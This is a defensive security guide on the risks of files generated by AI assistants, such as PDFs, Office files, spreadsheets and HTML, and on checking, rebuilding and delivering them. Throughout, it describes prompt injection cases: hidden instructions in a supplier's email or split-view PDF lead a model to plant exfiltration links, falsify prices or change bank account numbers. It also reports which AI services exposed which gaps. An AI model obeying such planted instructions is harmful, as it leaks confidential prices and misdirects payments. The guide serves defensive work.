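To test form changes, the researchers altered the standard US tax return so that printing it replaced the taxpayer's refund account number with another one. A script could restore the original number on screen immediately afterward. An attacker in the chair supplier's position could do the same with an order form.

These results are dated because the researchers tested versions from 2020 or earlier. According to PortSwigger's *Security researchers document their exploits in picking apart dozens of PDF software*, Müller expected vendors to have fixed the more serious problems soon afterwards, but described form modification as basically a feature. Only Safari and an old version of Edge resisted every attack. In both, the only remaining route was a link that the reader had to click.

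Browsers run scripts in PDFs, and their developers do not regard that as a flaw. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that forms use scripts to check what people type. These scripts have fewer functions than those on a web page and cannot read the cookies of the site that served the file. The reader must also interact with the document before it can print or submit form data, so that a PDF can't send data back as soon as someone opens it. In the 2018 version of Chrome that Müller and colleagues tested, a PDF could still do this. Text/plain's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren’t* (2024) points out that Firefox has a separate setting for scripts in PDFs, which its general JavaScript switch does not affect.

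Adobe's free Acrobat Reader has a sandbox called Protected Mode, which is on by default according to Adobe's *Protected Mode troubleshooting*. A stricter setting, Protected View, disables most features until the user clicks "Enable All Features" in a yellow bar, according to Adobe's *Protected View for PDFs*. In the full version of Acrobat, Protected View was off by default as of September 2025. Users can still click links when Protected View is on.

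A flaw in the viewer can defeat such protections. On 11 April 2026, Adobe released an update for Acrobat and Reader to fix CVE-2026-34621, which attackers were already exploiting (Adobe, 2026). Opening a malicious PDF was enough to trigger the attack, according to Malwarebytes' *Simply opening a PDF could trigger this Adobe Reader zero-day* (2026). A hidden script could then read files on the computer, send them to the attacker's server and fetch more scripts to run. The oldest known sample dates from 11 November 2025, so attackers had at least five months before the fix. The flaw let a script alter the application's own JavaScript objects, according to Help Net Security's *Adobe issues emergency fix for Acrobat Reader flaw exploited in the wild* (2026).

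PDF readers are attractive targets partly because scripts in a PDF can call special functions that run the reader's native code. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites past attacks on such functions in Adobe's and Foxit's software. A price comparison needs no scripts, so a company loses nothing by refusing them.

Links are harder to do without, and they can carry data. Suppose hidden text in the supplier's email makes the model add a link to the supplier's website, labelled "View product", with the competitors' prices in its address. The link sends nothing while the file is in the sandbox, but when the manager clicks it, their browser sends the prices to the supplier's website. The renderer's network rules do not apply to that browser.

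### Office files

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files can contain macros, which can do nearly anything the user's account can. The `.docm` and `.xlsm` formats and the old `.doc` and `.xls` formats can hold macros, but `.docx` and `.xlsx` cannot. A document tool that produces only `.docx` files therefore keeps macros out of the file itself.

A `.docx` can link to a template that Word downloads from a web address when it opens the document. The template can contain macros even though the document doesn't, and whoever controls the address can change the template after a scanner has approved the document. In 2022, attackers used a similar external reference to make Word load a web page, which then ran commands through a Windows troubleshooting tool. That attack, known as Follina, needed no macros. Microsoft fixed the flaw in June of that year.

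A linked image usually does less damage. When Word requests the image, the owner of the address learns that someone has opened the document, and from which network. If the address points to a network folder instead of a website, Windows may also try to log in to it, which is how the PDF tests captured password hashes.

Microsoft's main protection depends on where a file came from. Windows can attach a label, the Mark of the Web, to files from the internet. Office opens labelled files in Protected View, which is read-only and holds back outside content. Since 2022 Office has also blocked macros in labelled files with no button to allow them, so a user has to remove the label to run them. For a file without the label, Office normally shows a warning bar with a button that runs the macros.

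The label can be missing for ordinary reasons. Chrome tries to add it to downloads, but according to Chromium this is often impossible for files inside a downloaded archive or on disks that do not use Windows' standard file system. Company policy can also disable labelling. An assistant that saves the comparison straight to a shared drive may bypass labelling because no browser downloads the file.

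Protected View also blocks editing, so a manager who wants to correct one price in the comparison has to click "Enable Editing". Word may then load the template and the linked images.

### Formulas in spreadsheets and CSV files

An `.xlsx` file records a type for each cell, so a program can store text that begins with an equals sign as plain text. But openpyxl, a popular Python library for making spreadsheets, treats such text as a formula by default. If a supplier's product name begins with an equals sign and the model's code copies it into a cell, the name becomes a formula.

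CSV files store a table as plain text, with commas between the values and no record of their types. Excel has to infer the types when it opens the file, and it may read a value that begins with a plus, minus or "@" sign as a formula. A developer can't reject every value that begins with one of those characters, because a price quote may include a discount written as -5%.

Excel formulas could once start other programs fairly easily through a feature called Dynamic Data Exchange, but current versions turn this off by default. Formulas can still build a web address out of other cells. The supplier's product name could appear as a link to a brochure, whose address Excel builds from the competitors' prices. The formula takes those prices from neighboring cells, so unlike the link in the PDF, this one works even if the model never processed them or followed any instruction.

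A formula can also mislead the manager without connecting to the network. It could add 10% to the other suppliers' totals, or use the date to show one price while the manager compares quotes and a different one after the order. A viewer can't be expected to block this, because it is ordinary arithmetic.

### HTML and SVG

Some assistants deliver reports as web pages, often to make charts interactive. A browser automatically runs the scripts in an HTML file. What the scripts can do depends largely on where the browser loaded the page from.

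If the application serves the report from its own web address, a script in the report has the same authority as the application's own scripts. It may be able to read the manager's other documents there or send requests as the manager. text/plain calls this classic stored cross-site scripting and says that scripts in a PDF on the same site get no such authority. An SVG image carries the same risk when someone opens it as its own page, but the browser does not run its scripts when a web page displays it as an ordinary image.

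HTML also exposes more of the browser to attack than PDF does. *SoK* (2026), a survey of browser security, explains that scripts in a PDF stay in the low-privilege process that parses the document. Scripts in HTML can call functions that run in more privileged processes, such as the one that handles graphics, so an attacker can exploit a flaw in that code to gain those privileges.

A page opened from disk does not have a website's privileges, but it can still show a fake login form or create another file. In HTML smuggling, a script in the page assembles a malicious file inside the browser and offers it as a download. A mail filter that looks for programs finds only a web page. *Blind Eagle Uses Fake Court Notices to Deliver Remote Access Trojan* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that a hacking group was using this method against organisations in Latin America.

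### Opening and clicking

The table compares typical behaviour when the software is up to date and nobody has changed its settings.

| Content | When the file opens | What a click can do |
|---|---|---|
| Script in a PDF, in Chrome | Runs with few powers | Let it print or submit form data |
| Script in a PDF, in Acrobat with Protected View on | Does not run | "Enable All Features" lets it run |
| Link in a PDF | Nothing | Send whatever the address contains |
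| Macro in an Office file from the internet | Blocked | Nothing; the user must remove the label first |
| Macro in an unlabelled Office file | Blocked, with a warning | Run the macro |
| Remote template or linked image in a labelled Word file | Not loaded | "Enable Editing" can load it |
| Formula that builds a link | Shows the link | Send the contents of other cells |
| Script in an HTML file | Runs | Save a smuggled file, or submit a password |

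Warnings that a user can click past offer less protection when the file comes from an AI assistant, because the user asked for the document and may dismiss the warning as routine.

### Files meant for another AI system

The manager might forward the comparison to the finance department, where another assistant summarises it. Any instruction the supplier placed in the PDF then reaches a second model with different tools and permissions, and it arrives in a document from a colleague.

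The attacker can hide the instruction from people because software often extracts a PDF's text without rendering the page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDFs, argues that the extracted text may matter more for security than the visible page, since it determines what the model receives. Researchers had already shown in 2017 that a PDF's fonts could display one text to people and give another to online services.

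In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) systematically studied PDFs whose visible text differs from the text a program extracts, which they call split-view PDFs. A PDF stores character codes. The font supplies a shape to draw for each code, and a separate table can supply the letter it stands for, so that the text can be searched and copied. The PDF standard doesn't require the shape and the letter to match, so a code can draw an "R" on the page while the table turns it into an "A" for any program that extracts the text.

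The researchers generated PDFs with unusual combinations of features, compared how different programs displayed them and extracted their content, and reduced the differences to 25 distinct gaps. They found no direct counterpart to 14 of these in earlier research on PDF attacks against language models.

| Type of gap | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement text | 3 | The page shows "SAFE", and the file declares that the text is "FRAUD" |
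| Hidden text | 11 | White, transparent or tiny words, or words beyond the edge of the page |
| Reading order | 3 | A person reads across the rows, and the software reads down the columns |
| Font decoding | 8 | Font information is missing, so different programs recover different characters |

Hidden text is the familiar trick, but the other three types don't use it, so a filter that removes invisible words wouldn't catch them. The reading-order gaps could also cause errors in a document written in good faith. For example, software that reads a table comparing three quotes in the wrong order may attach a price to the wrong supplier.

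Liu and Ming tested 16 programs and services that process PDFs against the 25 gaps. Every gap worked against at least one of them. Adobe Acrobat was vulnerable to the fewest gaps (nine), and PDFium, the PDF component in Chrome, was vulnerable to the most (22).

The researchers then sent one-page documents to seven commercial AI services and asked for a summary or a short answer. They counted a gap as exposed if the model repeated the attacker's version in at least one of ten attempts. Of the 69 combinations of gap and service that met this threshold in the main summary test, 65 produced the attacker's version in at least eight of ten attempts. In 1,260 control runs without the gaps, no model gave the attacker's version.

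| Service | Gaps exposed through the developer interface | Gaps exposed in web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (Qwen-Long, and Qwen 3.5 in web chat) | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

Gemini's web chat appeared to read pictures of the pages, so the model got what a person would see. This protection held for documents of 40 and 80 pages. When the researchers extended the document to 120 pages with harmless material and put the attack on the last page, 21 gaps worked. The user sees no sign of a change, but the researchers suspect that the service switches to text extraction for long documents to save money.

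A better model does not necessarily help, because the substitution happens before the model receives anything. Three Anthropic models of very different strength, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7, had the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.4 had 21 and GPT-5.5 had 18, and the three that disappeared all involved text with an extreme size or position. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and their services may prepare PDFs differently, so the exact counts will go out of date.

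The study also does not measure how often models obey hidden instructions. Liu and Ming planted false claims and answers, such as an extra piece at the end of a review code, and tested whether the model reported them as part of the document. For the chair quotes, planting false content may be enough for an attacker. A hidden zero after a competitor's price would make the model read 190 euros as 1,900. Kimi's service filtered out most hidden paragraphs but often missed short additions like this within a visible line.

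Liu and Ming built a scanner that looks for the structures behind the gaps. It took under 0.3 seconds per academic paper on average, compared with over 20 seconds for rendering the pages and running text recognition on them. It detected all 25 of their own test files, but this is a weak test because they wrote the scanner's rules for those gaps. It also reported high-confidence font problems in 6.8% of ordinary academic papers. Liu and Ming checked 30 of these by hand and found that all were harmless and most were caused by LaTeX and related tools. Such a scanner might therefore flag a company's own reports if they are made with LaTeX.

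### Programs that open files without a person

A file can cause harm before anyone chooses to open it. Müller and colleagues made a 578-byte PDF that expands to 10 GB in memory, because the format allows several layers of compression. On Windows and a common Linux desktop, when the user opened the folder containing the PDF, the file manager ran out of memory trying to draw a preview. The Mac's file manager stopped before running out of memory. A limit on the size of the output file, such as the 20 MB limit in the earlier example, would not stop a file this small.

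Cloud storage services also generate previews, often with the same open-source libraries that desktop viewers use. The researchers did not attack any such service, for ethical reasons, but thought that many were probably vulnerable. They also pointed out that if a PDF makes the preview program include a file from the server, the thumbnail can reveal that file's contents. The preview program therefore needs the same isolation as a renderer.

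A search indexer extracts text from every document in a folder, including text that people can't see. If a company's assistant searches that index for answers, a hidden sentence in a document from last month may turn up in reply to an unrelated question. Liu and Ming note that this depends on how the system divides documents into passages and ranks them, so an attacker can't count on any one sentence reaching the model.

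Mail gateways unpack attachments to look for malware, and some also visit the links they find. A link that would otherwise send out its data only when clicked can therefore do so as soon as someone emails the report. In the company's logs, the gateway's visit would look like a routine security check.

A file written inside a sandbox can cause harm when a trusted program outside acts on it. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes this risk for AI coding tools.

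### Harmful structure and harmful meaning

Suppose the manager picks the second supplier, and the assistant produces a purchase order that should contain that supplier's bank details. Hidden text in the third supplier's email has led the model to enter a different account number. The PDF contains no scripts, links or hidden words, so it displays correctly and scanners pass it. The company then pays the wrong account.

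The altered tax form in the 2021 study had the same aim but used a script to swap the number. A program can find that script by examining the file's structure, without knowing anything about taxes. The danger in the purchase order is in its meaning, so a program would have to know the right number to detect the false one.

Split-view PDFs are structured to present different content to a person and a machine. A program can detect the disagreement by comparing the visible page with the extracted text, but it can't tell which version is true. If both versions contain the same false number, the program will find no disagreement.

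A sandbox can't catch misleading text or wrong numbers because it only limits what the renderer can reach, and printing them requires no special access. The company needs to take facts from, or check them against, a source that the email could not have influenced. The application can fill in bank account numbers from the company's supplier records instead of taking them from the model. If a supplier announces a new account, someone can confirm it by phoning the number already on file. The manager can easily check prices against the original quotes, as long as they read the quotes and not the assistant's summary. No record can confirm a claim such as "the third supplier offers the best value," so the manager has to judge it on the evidence.

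## Checking, rebuilding and delivering the file

A program can check whether the file that left the sandbox is a PDF and whether it contains anything that a price comparison doesn't need, though it can't judge whether the third supplier offers the best value. The weaker methods look for signs of an attack, and the stronger ones build a new file from the parts the company wants.

If the manager also wants the three original quotes added as extra pages, the third supplier's PDF brings in fonts, links and perhaps scripts that the company's renderer didn't create.

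### Confirming the file type

A file's extension can be changed by renaming the file, and the sender chooses the content type that accompanies an upload, so neither reliably identifies the format. A better check reads the file's signature, a few bytes near the start that identify the format (`%PDF` in a PDF). OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* recommends this check but warns against using it alone, because attackers can easily get around it.

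A polyglot, a file that is valid in two or more formats, can get around file checks. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found 15 real attacks that used polyglots, most often with an image as one of the formats. They also describe a fraud that would also work with a purchase order. The victim opens a PDF requesting a bank transfer and signs it digitally. The file is also a TIFF image that shows the request with a much larger sum. The attacker changes only the file extension, so the signature stays valid but the bank's computer opens the image.

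Many malware scanners identify a file's format first and then run only the checks for that format. In a 2020 test that Koch and colleagues cite, four leading commercial products detected none of 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java programs.

The company can be stricter with its own PDFs than with PDFs from outside. Its renderer always writes the signature at the beginning and nothing after the end marker, so a checker can refuse any file with extra data at either end. This stops the simplest polyglots, but not those that hide the second file in a comment or unused space in the middle.

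### Scanning for known malware

Some scanners examine a file without opening it, and others open it in a test environment and watch what happens. Ehteshamifar, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Easy to Fool?*, tested 41 of them on PDFs that exploited flaws known for several years. The researchers disguised the attacks with 19 techniques, alone and in combination, and confirmed that each file still worked. For one scanner, they measured how effective a disguise was as

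E = (files detected without the disguise but missed with it) ÷ (files detected without it).

A disguise counts as successful only if the scanner detects the same attack without it. Only one of the 41 scanners withstood every disguise. More than 80% of the disguises got past some scanners, and three combinations got past all but two. Some disguises made a scanner detect a file it had previously missed.

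Scanners have changed since 2019, and recent scores are much higher. In a July 2026 test by the laboratory AV-Comparatives, Elastic's product detected all of 1,000 recent malware samples, and Avast and Norton each detected 99.8%, according to AAP's *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up*. The test covered malware in general, so it is weak evidence about disguised PDFs. *PDFInspect* (2026) reports accuracies between 96.3% and 99.3% for five PDF classifiers in its developers' own test. If the best of them wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless files, a company making 10,000 documents a day would get 70 false alarms.

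Scanners also have trouble with PDFs that contain no malware, only a tempting link to a malicious website. *From Attachments to SEO* (Stivala et al., 2023) found that antivirus scores for such files were low. In a 2024 study, *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns*, researchers queried VirusTotal, a public scanning service, about the web addresses of 4,000 such PDFs every day for 17 months. They got an answer in only 14% of cases.

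The chair comparison shouldn't be uploaded to a public scanning service anyway, because that would give all three suppliers' prices to an outside company. The application could look up only the file's hash, a kind of fingerprint, but the service would have no record of a PDF that the renderer had just made. A local scanner is more useful for checking the supplier's attachment when it arrives, since that file may be a copy of a known attack.

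### Allowing only the expected structure

A structural check doesn't have to recognise attacks, because the company knows what its own renderer normally writes. For the chair comparison, a checker could permit:

- pages with text, embedded fonts and ordinary images
- bookmarks and links to other pages of the same document
- accessibility tags, which identify headings and table cells for screen readers
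- web links that exactly match an address in the company's supplier records.

The last rule has to cover the whole address, because a link to the supplier's real website could still carry the competitors' prices after the domain name.

If the comparison contains a script or an attachment, the application should refuse the file and alert someone, because an earlier control has probably failed. It should be more tolerant of the appended quotes, since a supplier may have a good reason to include a form or a link. *Sanitizing PDFs*, part of the manual for the Python library pikepdf, describes functions that remove scripts, attachments, multimedia, and actions that open websites or start programs. The library deliberately has no function to remove everything risky at once. Removing XFA, an old Adobe form format, usually leaves a single page that is blank except for an error message.

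Two programs can read the same damaged or ambiguous PDF differently. The checker should therefore write a new file from what it parsed and discard the original. The manager's viewer is then less likely to find an object the checker missed.

Permitted elements can still contain hidden information. According to pikepdf, a word may be split across several drawing commands, covered by a white rectangle, or repeated in an invisible text layer. A hijacked renderer could hide the three quotes in any of these ways, and a tool that examines only the structure can't reliably find them.

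### Converting to PDF/A

PDF/A is a family of international standards for archiving documents. An archived file should look the same decades later, so the first three versions forbid scripts, encryption and actions that start programs, and require the file to contain its own fonts. These rules also make the file safer to open.

PDF/A-1 forbids attachments, PDF/A-2 allows only other PDF/A files, and PDF/A-3 allows any kind of file. A company that wants the standard for security should therefore choose one of the first two, although both still allow web links. Some levels also require every character on the page to have a text equivalent for extraction, but a validator doesn't check that the two match. A PDF can therefore pass even if people see one price and software extracts another.

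WeasyPrint can write PDF/A directly. A line in a file's metadata identifies it as PDF/A, but an attacker can add that line to any PDF, so the company needs a validator such as the open-source veraPDF. Developers often convert existing PDFs to PDF/A with Ghostscript, which exposes Ghostscript to the supplier's file.

### Content disarm and reconstruction

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) rebuilds a file from permitted elements only. A CDR product might copy the paragraphs, tables and images from a supplier's Word document into a new one and leave out any macros, so it doesn't have to work out whether they are malicious.

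Rebuilding a file is simplest for images, where a program can decode the picture and save only its visible content in a new file. Koch and colleagues built such a tool for image polyglots, and it cleaned every file in a random sample they checked by hand. A company can do something similar with its own spreadsheets. The application reads the values, writes product names as text and prices as numbers, and adds totals using formulas the company's developers wrote.

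Published test results for commercial CDR are so good that they provide little information. SecureIQLab's *2024 Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR) Validation Report* gives OPSWAT's Deep CDR 100% in every category it tested, but does not state how many files were in any category. According to the report, a failure also has meaning only in relation to the customer's policy. For example, a signed macro left in the file is not a failure if the policy permits signed macros.

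In September 2026, OPSWAT (2026) announced that its product had passed all of more than 300 cases, in about 50 file formats, in a test by AV-Comparatives. The numbers come from the vendor's press release. They also leave room for failures. If the cases were a random sample of attacks, a product that missed 1% of attacks would still pass 300 of them with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is not well above 1%, but real attackers look for files that the product fails on. OPSWAT says this is the third laboratory to give the same product a perfect result.

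In *New Study From Cisa Cdr Reduces Risk Content In Files By 98*, another vendor, Sasa Software, reports on a pilot by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Three CDR products in a chain reduced "risk content" in email attachments by more than 98%, compared with a scanner that looks for known threats. That figure probably counts harmless macros along with dangerous ones, so it measures how much the products removed more than how many attacks they stopped. There is little independent research. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* criticizes the literature for stressing the importance of CDR without discussing its effectiveness and drawbacks in detail.

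Buyers should also test what the product does to ordinary files. OPSWAT says in its announcement that Deep CDR preserves formulas, but elsewhere it presents removing them as a protection against malicious links. Different policy settings may explain this, but buyers need to know whether the product will keep their formulas.

### How Dangerzone rebuilds a document

If the supplier's document takes over the CDR program that rebuilds it as a Word file or PDF, the attacker can write the "clean" file. Dangerzone avoids this by allowing only pixels out of the sandbox. The nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains this free program for journalists, who often have to open files from strangers. Its original developer, Micah Lee, compared the method to printing a document and scanning it back in, according to the foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with*.

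The conversion works like this:

1. Dangerzone passes the document into a container without opening it.
2. Inside the container, the conversion software runs under gVisor, with no network connection and no way to change the system files.
3. If the document isn't a PDF, LibreOffice converts it to one. The sandbox then draws every page as pixels.
4. The sandbox sends the pixels to the part of Dangerzone that runs on the user's computer.
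5. That part turns the pixels into images, runs text recognition if the user wants searchable text, and builds a new PDF.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone-image* specifies exactly what the sandbox sends. First comes the number of pages, in four bytes. For each page there is then a width w and a height h, also four bytes each, followed by the red, green and blue values of every pixel, which take up

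3 × w × h bytes.

At 150 dots per inch, an A4 page is about 1,240 by 1,754 pixels, or 6.5 MB before compression.

In a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, a developer explained that the sandbox returns raw pixels instead of a finished PDF because the document may have compromised the sandbox. A compromised sandbox could put a new exploit in a PDF, but with raw pixels it can return only a picture, though that picture may be false. Any sequence of colour values is a valid picture, so the receiving program doesn't need a complicated parser.

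The receiving program still has to check the three kinds of number. Four bytes can hold a width of more than four billion pixels, and a program that reserved memory for such a page would crash. A company that copies this design should set its own limits on page count and dimensions.

Error messages can also carry an attack out of the sandbox. In April 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in iTerm2, a Mac terminal program, that let printed text trigger actions. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *April is the cruelest month* (2026) explains that Dangerzone's command-line version may print text from a hostile document, but it replaces the control characters first. Dangerzone's developers also ran an exploit for copy.fail, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed the same month that lets an ordinary user gain administrator rights. The exploit failed inside Dangerzone because gVisor does not support the vulnerable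 protocol.

In a 12-day audit in December 2023, the security company Include Security found three low-risk problems in Dangerzone and its website, and nothing more serious. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone receives favorable audit*, the auditors also listed the text-recognition engine, which then ran in a second container, as a possible route of attack. In *Dangerzone 0.8.0 is out* (2024), the foundation announced that it had moved the second half of the conversion to the host, and argued that this was no less safe because the boundary around the sandbox had not changed. Pixels are a much simpler input than a PDF, but text recognition takes a large program, so a company that processes thousands of strangers' files could reasonably give it its own sandbox.

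### What rebuilding costs

A PDF made from pixels has no working links, form fields or bookmarks. It also loses its accessibility tags, so a manager who uses a screen reader may hear the prices without knowing which supplier each belongs to. The file is usually larger, and it is hard to edit. If the original was a spreadsheet, the formulas are lost too.

Rebuilding is also slow. *vs Dangerzone*, written by the developer of the competing tool pdf-defang, says that Dangerzone takes minutes per file while pdf-defang takes milliseconds. Text recognition accounts for some of that time. In July 2026, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone 0.11.0 released* (2026) reported that text recognition was up to six times faster in internal tests.

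Text recognition that reads 99.5% of characters correctly will make about ten errors on a page of 2,000 characters. The manager still sees the right price, but a search or a second AI system may find 139 euros where the page shows 189. But the new text comes from the visible page, so tricks that give people and software different text mostly stop working. Very faint or tiny words may remain in the new text if the recognition engine can read them.

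For the purchasing department, it makes sense to treat the comparison and the appended quotes differently. The comparison comes from the company's own template, so the application can check its structure and keep its tags and links. The application can turn the quotes into pixels, because the manager only needs to read them. Each quote should have its own sandbox, so that the third supplier's file can't alter the other suppliers' prices.

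### Isolating the checker

Every check that looks inside a PDF has to parse it, and an attacker can exploit the checker's parser just as they can the renderer's. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) reports that Google scans Gmail attachments for viruses inside gVisor. A document service can similarly run each check in a new sandbox with no network connection and limits on time and memory. The file size limit should apply to the decompressed contents, as OWASP advises for any file that an application will unpack.

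The checker should return as little as possible, such as a pass or fail, a page count and the new copy of the file. But a hijacked checker can return "pass" for a dangerous file. A pixel rebuild is stronger partly because the application doesn't have to rely on a verdict from the sandbox.

### Delivering the file

The application now has to get the PDF to the manager and to nobody else. Most of the work is ordinary web security:

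- **A separate domain.** The application should serve files from a domain it uses for nothing else. If a script in an HTML report does run there, it has no authority over the main application. A subdomain is a weaker choice because it can share cookies with the main site.
- **Download headers.** TrueFileSize's *File upload security checklist* sets three. `Content-Disposition: attachment` makes the browser save the file instead of displaying it, a fixed `Content-Type` identifies it as a PDF, and `X-Content-Type-Options: nosniff` stops the browser from guessing another type.
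- **Generated names.** The application stores the file under a random identifier. The Department for Education's *Handling files*, a UK government standard, requires applications to ignore supplied file names. The name the manager sees can come from the date and the type of report.
- **Access checks.** pompelmi's *File Upload Security Best Practices* recommends looking up the file and checking the user's permission on every request. An unguessable address is not enough, because people forward links.

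The separate domain makes the access check harder because the browser doesn't send the manager's login cookie there. Instead, the main application can check the manager's permission and then issue a signed link that works for, say, five minutes. Someone who steals the link can use it until it expires, but a link in last month's email won't work.

These headers have no effect once the manager opens the saved file. For Office documents, the next protection is Protected View, which depends on the Mark of the Web. If the assistant saves files straight to a shared Windows drive, the company should have the saving program add the mark, and should confirm that the drive's file system keeps it.

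The company should also avoid delivering documents inside archives or disk images. Koch and colleagues describe a campaign that spread the banking malware IcedID through a password-protected ZIP file. The ZIP file contained a disk image that held a polyglot and exploited a Windows flaw to avoid the mark.

### Testing with harmless files

A tester can find most failures without using a real exploit. To check a scanner, the tester can use the EICAR file, a short, harmless text that antivirus makers have agreed to detect. To check for leaks, the tester puts a random marker, such as a made-up company name, in places the renderer must not reach, like a decoy password file, an environment variable or another customer's folder. Test documents then try to include the contents of each place.

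The tester has to search the finished PDF's text, metadata and attachments for the markers, and run text recognition on images of its pages, to catch leaks like the one through LibreOffice's media flaw.

To find unexpected requests, the tester sets up a listener, a server that records every web request and DNS lookup it receives. Each test document uses a different host name, so the log shows which document caused a request. A second listener on an internal test address can stand in for the metadata service.

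If the listener records no request, the test document may simply not work, as with Verity's first attempt on AWS. The tester should first run each document on an isolated test system with the protections off and confirm that the listener records the request. The tester can then turn on one control at a time, because with every control on, the network block would hide a developer's failure to escape a product name.

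Each bug that the company fixes, or reads about in another product, can become a permanent test:

| Past bug | Harmless test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Markup in a title (Local Deep Research) | A title containing tags for bold text | The tags appear as text |
| Encoded path (TCPDF) | An image path to a decoy picture, with the slashes encoded once and twice | The decoy picture does not appear |
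| Redirect (WeasyPrint) | An approved test address that redirects to the internal listener | The listener records nothing |
| Response as an attachment (pdfmake) | An attachment field naming the listener | No request and no attachment |
| Image that hangs the program (jsPDF) | A test job that never finishes | The job ends on time and the next one works |
| Link in the output folder | A link to a decoy settings file | The application refuses it |

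Variants matter because TCPDF's first fix blocked only the plain form of the attack. The company should run the tests whenever it updates the renderer, a wrapper or the sandbox image, since an update can change a default. It should also test ordinary quotes, such as the one for the "100% wool" chair, to check that the controls haven't damaged them.

Outside testers will think of attacks the developers missed. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Pwning Santa before the bad guys do* (December 2025) offered a bounty for documents that could bypass any of Dangerzone's defences.

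### From the supplier's email to the manager's download

Suppose the third supplier tries every attack at once, through the email, the logo and the attached PDF. The company uses typed fields, the purchasing department's network and file rules, and the checks above.

| Control, in order | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter and scan of the attachment | Crude hidden instructions, known malware | Reworded instructions, new malware, hostile markup |
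| Limits on the assistant's other tools | Sending the rival quotes by web or email without approval | Instructions that change the comparison |
| Typed fields and escaping | A frame in a product name, an image address containing rival prices | A false price in a valid field, a crafted logo that an employee has approved |
| No network and few files for the renderer | Requests to the metadata service, reading the application's passwords | Changes to the PDF itself |
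| Single-use sandbox with limits | Endless rendering, most attempts to reach the host or another job | Altered prices or hidden data in this PDF |
| Copying out one ordinary file | A link to the application's settings, an oversized file | Any PDF of normal size |
| Structural check of the comparison | Scripts, attachments, unapproved web links | Hidden text, a viewer exploit in a font or image, false prices |
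| Pixel rebuild of the appended quotes | Scripts, links, font exploits and most hidden text in the supplier's PDF | Anything visible on its pages |
| Separate domain, headers and access checks | A script using the application's authority, strangers with an old link | The contents of the file |
| Manager's check against the original quotes | A price that differs from the quote | A misleading claim in the quote itself |

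The company's template doesn't use the supplier's fonts, and the renderer normally writes its own clean copy of each image, so the exploit can reach the viewer only if the logo has first compromised the renderer. A company that considers this likely can convert the comparison to pixels too, but the comparison will then lose its links and accessibility tags.

Altering a price is a much easier attack, since one successful hidden instruction is enough. Because the quotes are appended, the manager can turn to the second supplier's page and see 190 euros where the comparison lists 900.
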